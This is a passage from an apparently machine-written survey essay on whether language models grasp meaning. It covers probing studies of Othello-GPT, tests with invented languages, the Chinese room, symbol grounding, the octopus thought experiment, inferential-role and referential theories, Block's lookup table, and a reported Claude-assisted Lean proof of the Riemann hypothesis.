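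Vafa and colleagues found the same problem in models trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all the turns made by one model, trained on shortest routes between places, were possible, and a probe could read its current location 91% of the time. But it scored only 10% on the test of whether it treated two routes to the same place alike. When the researchers replaced about one turn in ten with the possible turn the model ranked lowest, the share of routes it completed correctly fell from 99% to 6%.

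They also tested large language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information, but scored only 21% when different sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open. A newer model that reasons before answering would probably do better, but the test is still useful because it doesn't require a probe or access to the model's activity.

Later work supports parts of the original claim. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all seven learned the board's layout in similar ways. But models that learn the same layout can still treat two move sequences differently when both lead to the same board position.

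Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, returned to the version trained on random games and added up the probability it gave to all illegal moves, instead of checking only its top prediction. The total was low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes of the model's internal activity could tell legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move had broken. The researchers did not test whether changing this activity would make the model break the rules, leaving that to future work.

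So even the best version doesn't follow the rules perfectly. It may work out the board from many local rules, each tied to particular squares, instead of one general procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for parts of the network that respond to such rules. Local rules could still produce an accurate board, as they do for most of the game.

Ordinary language models have many more things to represent, and nobody can check them against a complete list. Still, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that models process equivalent questions in different languages through shared internal circuits. Changing a few features in the last layers could switch the language of the output. So at least part of what these models compute about a question doesn't depend on its wording, as one would expect if they represented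 concepts.

### Languages nobody has written

Another approach is to study only the model's answers but remove the familiar associations. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to models in plain English and asked them to use the languages without seeing any examples. In September 2026, they reported results from GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, which they tested in two settings, one where it reasoned before answering. Each model did each task 50 times.

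The title refers to a popular description of language models. The researchers reject a strong version of it, the claim that a model's behaviour depends only on surface patterns, such as which symbols tend to occur together. In their tasks, relying on these patterns tends to produce wrong answers.

One group of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. A model might produce these pairs just because they were in the prompt. The researchers therefore compared an ordinary request for a story with two prompts that listed the pairs. One asked for a story in normal English, and the other said that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. These are the typical shares of rare pairs in the stories, after the researchers removed any surrounding text:

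| Model | No pairs listed | Pairs listed, English story | Pairs listed, new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen 3, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

Seeing the pairs had a small effect, while the instruction to use them had a very large one. The exception was Llama, which hardly used the pairs and whose results for the two prompts that listed them were not reliably different. However, the test doesn't check whether the text in the new language tells a story, so a model could pass by stringing the pairs together.

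In another group, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each verb and mark it with "-qw". When the instructions also required the second verb to be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less similar verbs, as measured by cosine, so the instruction affected their choices. But a system that stored only similarity scores could do the same if something told it to pick a verb with a low score.

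The translation tasks are more demanding. In one, the models had to translate between two invented systems while following about 15 rules. These are the endings for tense:

| | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | -qw | -jx | -kz |
| Second system | -jx | -kz | -qw |

A model that copied "-qw" would turn the past into the future. The harder task had about 17 rules and used mostly numbers and punctuation. The right answer shared no characters with the prompt. For example, where the prompt had "two", the answer needed "2".

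Zimmerman and colleagues scored each answer by counting the short runs of characters it shared with the correct answer and taking the cosine. They scored random strings the same way, including some made only from selected characters. On the easier task, every model scored higher than the random strings. On the harder task, the typical score was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and zero for OLMo and Llama, which did no better than random strings of selected characters. Qwen with reasoning sometimes got the answer exactly right.

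Random strings are a weak baseline, because an answer with the right symbols in roughly the right format could beat them even if it got every relation wrong. The exact matches are much better evidence, because a single copied ending would have made the match fail. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 typical strings from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts. A program that continues text by counting sequences in those collections produced at most an occasional correct symbol.

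Zimmerman and colleagues argue that some of these answers make sense only given what the instructions mean. One clear case is enough for this argument, so the many failures don't refute it. But the failures show that the models still depend on familiar forms, since performance fell sharply when the models had to express the same kinds of relations in unfamiliar symbols. The researchers don't claim that the models reason or understand as people do, and they examined only the models' answers, not their internal activity.

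Their argument succeeds against the view that models only repeat common sequences of symbols, but it is weaker evidence that models have the concepts involved. To translate "-qw", a model can find its label, "past tense", in the description of the first system and look for the same label in the second. This would work just as well if the label were a nonsense word like "florp". The model has to follow a new rule, which simple counting can't do, but it doesn't need to know that the past comes before the present.

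### A cup with a hole in it

A rich enough set of word associations could produce human-like similarities, and a probe could extract a lot of information from it, so neither result by itself is good evidence of a concept. Two tests are more informative. The first is whether a state inside the model stays the same when different descriptions lead to the same situation. The second is whether changing that state changes only the consequences that should depend on it.

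The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games comes closest to passing. Probes can read the board from its activations, and it responds alike to different move sequences that lead to the same board. Changing a disc in its internal board also leads it to predict the moves that are legal on the changed board, even if that board is impossible in a real game. Associations between moves can't easily explain all of this. But its representation of a disc is limited because it covers only which moves are legal, and the model can't explain anything or apply the concept outside the game. The version trained on championship games also predicts mostly legal moves, but it responds differently to the same board depending on the moves that led there, which suggests that it relies more on familiar sequences.

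The evidence for ordinary words is less complete because Xu and colleagues found human-like similarities but didn't change the vectors to see what would happen. A researcher could do this with a story about a cup by leaving the text alone and changing the model's activity so that it represents the cup as having a hole in the bottom. If the model has a concept of a cup, it should predict that coffee will end up on the table but that the cup will still hold pencils, and its answers about the cup's colour should stay the same. If the change only strengthens associations with holes and leaks, words like "drip" and "puddle" will become more likely even when the cup is full of pencils.

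## Whether the right associations could amount to meaning

Suppose the experiment with the cup succeeded, and changing one internal state altered only the answers it should. Some philosophers would still say that the word "cup" means nothing to the model. Others would say that the word could refer to cups even if the experiment had failed. They disagree partly about what models can do and partly about what "meaning" is.

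### Symbols explained by more symbols

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers.

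He was thinking of programs like Roger Schank's, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. People infer that he didn't eat it, though the story doesn't mention this, and Schank's program could give the same answer.

Searle supposes that the rules become so good that his answers match a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer that runs the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. In his terms, a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (a connection between the symbols and what they are about).

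This argument applies to every program, however good its answers and however well organised its internal states. Searle says that we are machines ourselves, and that another machine with the same causal powers as a brain could understand too, perhaps even with a different chemistry, but never just by running a program.

The usual reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system, including the rules and his notes, might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But what is true of a person need not be true of every system inside the person. Your visual system works out how far away a cup is by comparing the images from your two eyes, and you may have no idea how to make that comparison. Searle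 also says that the Chinese part of the man would know only which squiggles follow which. But that is the point in dispute, and the other side's only evidence against it is the good answers, so the thought experiment does little to settle the dispute.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad agrees that symbols alone are not enough and proposes what is missing. He asks how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where looking up one unfamiliar symbol leads endlessly to others. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on that language and their experience of the world, as people who decipher ancient scripts do. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way, and that this is closer to the task facing a computer with only symbols.

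His solution is to connect some of the words to the senses. A learner first stores something like copies of how horses look, which are enough to tell two horses apart. The learner then finds the features that distinguish horses from donkeys and everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. Other words can get their meaning from definitions, such as "a foal is a young horse". Landauer and Dumais later suggested much the same.

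Searle had already rejected a similar idea. He argued that the man in the room would still only be matching shapes even if some of the Chinese symbols came from a robot's camera.

### An octopus on the line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply Harnad's worry to language models. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. For example, a guest who says "It's cold in here" may want someone to close the window. Intents are about things outside language, such as windows, and a model that learns only from text never encounters them. So Bender and Koller argue that it can't learn which intents go with which expressions, however much text it gets.

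"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates this with a story. Two people, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being caught, because B often said that. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has no idea what to suggest.

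Bender and Koller gave A's question to GPT-2, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models would almost certainly produce some usable advice. The octopus heard only two people chatting, while a model learns from what a vast number of people have written about bears, sticks and weapons. The amount of text evidently matters a great deal for giving advice, though Bender and Koller say it is irrelevant to their point. A model that had learned only from text and could not see would still be unable to pick a coconut out of a pile of fruit, but a test made up entirely of words doesn't measure that ability.

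Bender and Koller's argument also doesn't cover many of today's models. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with pictures or other information about what speakers intend. They also accept that a model of computer code could get partial grounding from unit tests, which list the outputs a program should give for certain inputs. Many current models learn from images, and companies train them further on people's judgements of their answers. So the argument doesn't show that these models' words lack meaning, and the models' success doesn't refute it.

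### A place among other words

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) object that the octopus story assumes meaning depends on reference, the relation between a word and the things it picks out. Some meaningful phrases, such as "perpetual motion machine", pick out nothing. Even with ordinary objects, having seen examples doesn't explain how people use the word. People can imagine postage stamps made of glass, stamps bigger than a house, or stamps that intelligent ants make out of scent, though nobody considered these when they learned the word. Very roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered.

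On this view, the meaning of "stamp" is largely its place among "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Philosophers call such theories inferential-role or conceptual-role theories. They suit physics well. The equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately. Most people who use it couldn't say what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about mass aren't meaningless.

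A role is more than a set of associations, though. Co-occurrence counts could show that "stamp" goes with "payment" and "delivery", but not that the stamp pays for the delivery. Piantadosi and Hill therefore say that researchers can't tell from a model's training text whether its words have the right roles, and have to find out how its internal states relate to each other.

They think a model could learn these roles from text because people's concepts helped produce the text. In the same way, you can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, because gravity produced them. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, had no zinc ions in its training data, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

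Translation is another example. "Cup" and "mug" have similar neighbours in English, and so do their French equivalents, so the word vectors of the two languages form roughly similar patterns. Piantadosi and Hill mention that researchers have lined up such patterns and translated between languages without starting from any matched words. Bender and Koller admit that very accurate translation of this kind would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless a system can translate without understanding. The translation results also show that the easier version of Harnad's dictionary problem has a solution, since relations among words can lead a learner from an unknown language to a known one, but these relations don't help a learner who knows no language yet.

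Relations can also leave a choice open. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means "and" only if it combines with the symbols for "true" and "false" in the right way. Suppose an unknown language has two symbols, a and b, and a third, ∗, that combines them like this:

| ∗ | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | b |
| b | b | b |

If a is "true" and b is "false", ∗ means "and", because the result is true only when both parts are true. If a is "false" and b is "true", ∗ means "or". Both readings fit every entry. Adding more logical symbols wouldn't help, since you could swap "and" with "or" throughout and leave "not" as it is. Watching which sentences people assert when it's raining would help more. A whole language has far more structure than this table, so it probably allows fewer readings, but it isn't guaranteed to allow only one.

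*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories based on inference need some contact with the world, such as the link between seeing a cat and saying "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill could accept much of this. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and they cite work by Patel and Pavlick in which models needed only a few grounded examples to match their words to the world. On their account, the octopus has only part of the meaning of "coconut", just as people understood "water" before they knew its chemical composition. Many people blind from birth likewise understand colour words without being able to pick out colours.

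Their evidence that models have the right roles is weaker than their case for the theory. In 2022 they relied partly on similarity judgements and Winograd sentences, and a system can do well on both without having the right roles. Changing a disc in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board was a better kind of test.

### Borrowing a word's history

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) separates reference from knowledge altogether. In its example, ants leave tracks in the sand that happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, a logic student, sends the same words in a text message. Luke's message is false, because Gödel proved this, but it is still about Peano. Luke's word therefore refers to Peano, while the ants' tracks refer to nobody.

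Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was false. He still refers to Peano when he uses the name, because he got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. In the same way, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they rely on experts who can tell the difference.

Mandelkern and Linzen take these ideas from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is made of a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets associate the same inferences with the word "water", but the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. This is a problem for Piantadosi and Hill's remark that the right relations between concepts let you determine reference, unless those relations include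 a word's connection to the liquid itself.

If reference depends on a word's history, a language model might inherit reference from its training text, which is full of words that people used to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of experience does not prevent its words from referring. In their view, whether they refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers, and they leave that question open.

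*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that borrowing a word requires a certain intention. According to Kripke, speakers must intend to use a name for the same thing as the people they learned it from. Mandelkern and Linzen had already answered that young children use words successfully without any clear idea of a speech community, so the intention can't be very demanding, and we shouldn't hold models to a higher standard. They acknowledge that even a simple intention might require consciousness or goals of one's own.

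The final example is Izzy, who has been isolated since birth and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. He learns to write competently, and most people would agree that his words refer to things he has never encountered. But Izzy is a person, and one of his messages is "Get me out of here!" It is easy to credit him with intentions, but the dispute is about whether a model has any.

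If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, referring to something takes much less than understanding it. Luke would fail the simplest quiz about Peano, but the name still refers to Peano when Luke uses it. A vocabulary score would then be a poor guide to whether a system's words refer, since they could refer even if the score were very low.

### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that looks up everything it says. Programmers write out every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side responds sensibly, perhaps as an imaginary Aunt Bertha would. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and types the next line. It would respond as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

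Block concludes that whether an answer is intelligent depends partly on how the system produced it. He says that a machine with its own methods of learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own, so his argument, unlike Searle's, is not against programs in general.

Block estimates that the table would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, which invites the objection that it could not exist. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition of intelligence. McDermott (2013) raises a different objection in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Somebody might create the table by automatically rewriting an intelligent program, and it would then be unclear why the rewritten version should lack intelligence. This weakens the comparison with a toaster.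 Even so, the original program would have worked out the answers before anyone asked the questions.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, agrees that Block is right in principle and calculates how little this matters in practice. He estimates, very generously, that the universe could store 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of possible messages roughly doubles with each character. The table runs out of room when

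2ⁿ = 10²⁰⁰, so n ≈ 664 characters

This is less than a minute of conversation. Shieber adds that a judge who chooses questions at random can also learn how a system would respond to the questions nobody asks. If a system could respond sensibly to at most half of all possible questions, the chance that it would respond sensibly to more than three quarters of k random ones is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions.

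This argument rules out a lookup table for an open conversation, but not for a fixed test. The 80 TOEFL items need only 80 entries, and a model that has seen a test in training may have something like this table. Choosing questions at random doesn't rule out other shortcuts. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives about 10²⁰ ways to choose a word and four options, which is too many to list, but Turney's script could attempt nearly any of them without storing answers. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, not to have shown that the Turing test is enough to establish intelligence.

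### Kinds of understanding

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. They may not all have had the same sense in mind, and a machine's way of understanding might differ from a person's. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), Mitchell and Krakauer's review of the arguments, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), concluded that researchers need to define "different modes of understanding".

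Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose three kinds and tie each to something researchers can look for inside a model:

| Kind | What the model needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | one internal state for a thing, however people describe it | a state for the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | links between such states that represent facts and keep up with changes | Michael Jordan is a basketball player |
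| Principled | a compact rule in place of many memorised cases | solving new problems after a long period of memorising |

The last example was discovered by accident, when a researcher went on holiday and forgot to stop training a model that seemed only to be memorising its training examples. Long after it had learned them, the model suddenly began to solve new ones. When this happens, a model's internal workings usually become simpler, as they would if a rule had replaced a list of memorised answers.

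Templeton and colleagues found the state for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and only that bridge produced its strongest responses. When the researchers forced the state to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the state affects what the model writes, but it is less informative than the result of flipping a disc in Othello, because nothing about the bridge implies that Claude is a bridge.

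Searle agreed with the suggestion that understanding comes in degrees. He said that he understood English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all, and that a computer understands nothing, just as he understood no Chinese. Beckmann and Queloz assume that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. Searle would reject this if it meant that a program could understand.

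Their scheme lets researchers ask how a model produced a particular answer without first settling whether models in general understand. They argue that a single model uses crude methods alongside sophisticated ones, so a memorised phrase may produce one answer and a general rule the next. This mix of methods would help explain how a model can define a rhyme scheme correctly and then fail to use it.

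### What a new proof changes

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's newsletter article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed it.

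Some critics say that language models only report associations. If this means that they repeat or blend what people have already written, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge refutes it. Nobody had written such a proof before, and Lean, a proof checker, rejects any step that doesn't follow, however plausible it sounds. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and a checker lets a system discard its failed attempts. But there are so many possible sequences of steps that blind guessing would never have succeeded, so the search must have found valid steps far more often than chance would.

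A critic could reply that patterns learned from earlier mathematics guided the search, and that these are associations too. That may be true, but the patterns would then have to reflect which statements follow from which. This is a large part of what inferential-role theories mean by meaning, so calling the patterns associations would no longer contrast them with understanding.

Lean checks the steps of Claude's proof but not how Claude found them, and Block's point about answers applies to proofs as well. Claude can't have used a lookup table, but only a study of its internal activity could show whether it relied on general principles, a great many local patterns or some mixture.

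The proof also doesn't settle the dispute about reference. Lean works entirely by the form of symbols, and Searle could carry out its checks by hand without knowing what a prime number is. His argument already supposes that the program's answers are as good as a person's, so a good proof doesn't count against it. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, if Claude's word "prime" refers to primes, it would have done so even if the proof had failed. People don't learn about primes by looking at them, as they do with coconuts, and *Agentic Large Language Models* includes "prime number" among the concepts that perception doesn't directly ground, even for people. So an advance in mathematics is good evidence about inference, but not about whether a model could recognise a coconut.

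### Disagreements about facts and about a word

Here is how four of the positions answer the same questions about a model that has learned only from text:

| | Searle | Bender and Koller | Piantadosi and Hill | Mandelkern and Linzen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could it answer as well as a person in any conversation? | He supposes so | No | Possibly | They don't discuss it |
| Could it pick out a coconut? | Irrelevant | No | No | Irrelevant to reference |
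| What would give its words meaning? | The causal powers of a brain | A link to what speakers intend | The right relations among its internal states | For reference, the right history |

The first row raises a question of fact. Bender and Koller predict that such a model will fail a sensitive enough test, which someone could check by building and testing one. Results since 2020 count against the prediction, though many of the best models have learned from more than text. Whether a model's internal states have the right relations is also a question of fact, and researchers have begun to answer it for small systems like Othello-GPT. Whether a model has the intention needed to borrow a word is only partly a question of fact, because philosophers don't agree on what the intention involves.

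In the second row, Bender and Koller agree with Piantadosi and Hill that the octopus couldn't find the coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that it hasn't learned the meaning of the word, while Piantadosi and Hill conclude that it has learned part of the meaning. No experiment with an octopus would settle this, because both pairs expect the same result and disagree about what to call it.

Searle treats it as a causal fact that brains produce understanding, and says science has to find out which other materials could do the same. But in his Chinese room argument, neither the answers a program gives nor its internal states could be evidence that it understands, because he could reproduce both by following the rules. He would still have to say what observation could show that a machine had the right causal powers, and the argument doesn't provide a way to do that.

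The choice of definition still has practical consequences. To find a loophole in a contract, a model needs to get the inferences right, whether or not it has ever seen a contract, but a robot needs to recognise a coconut to fetch one.
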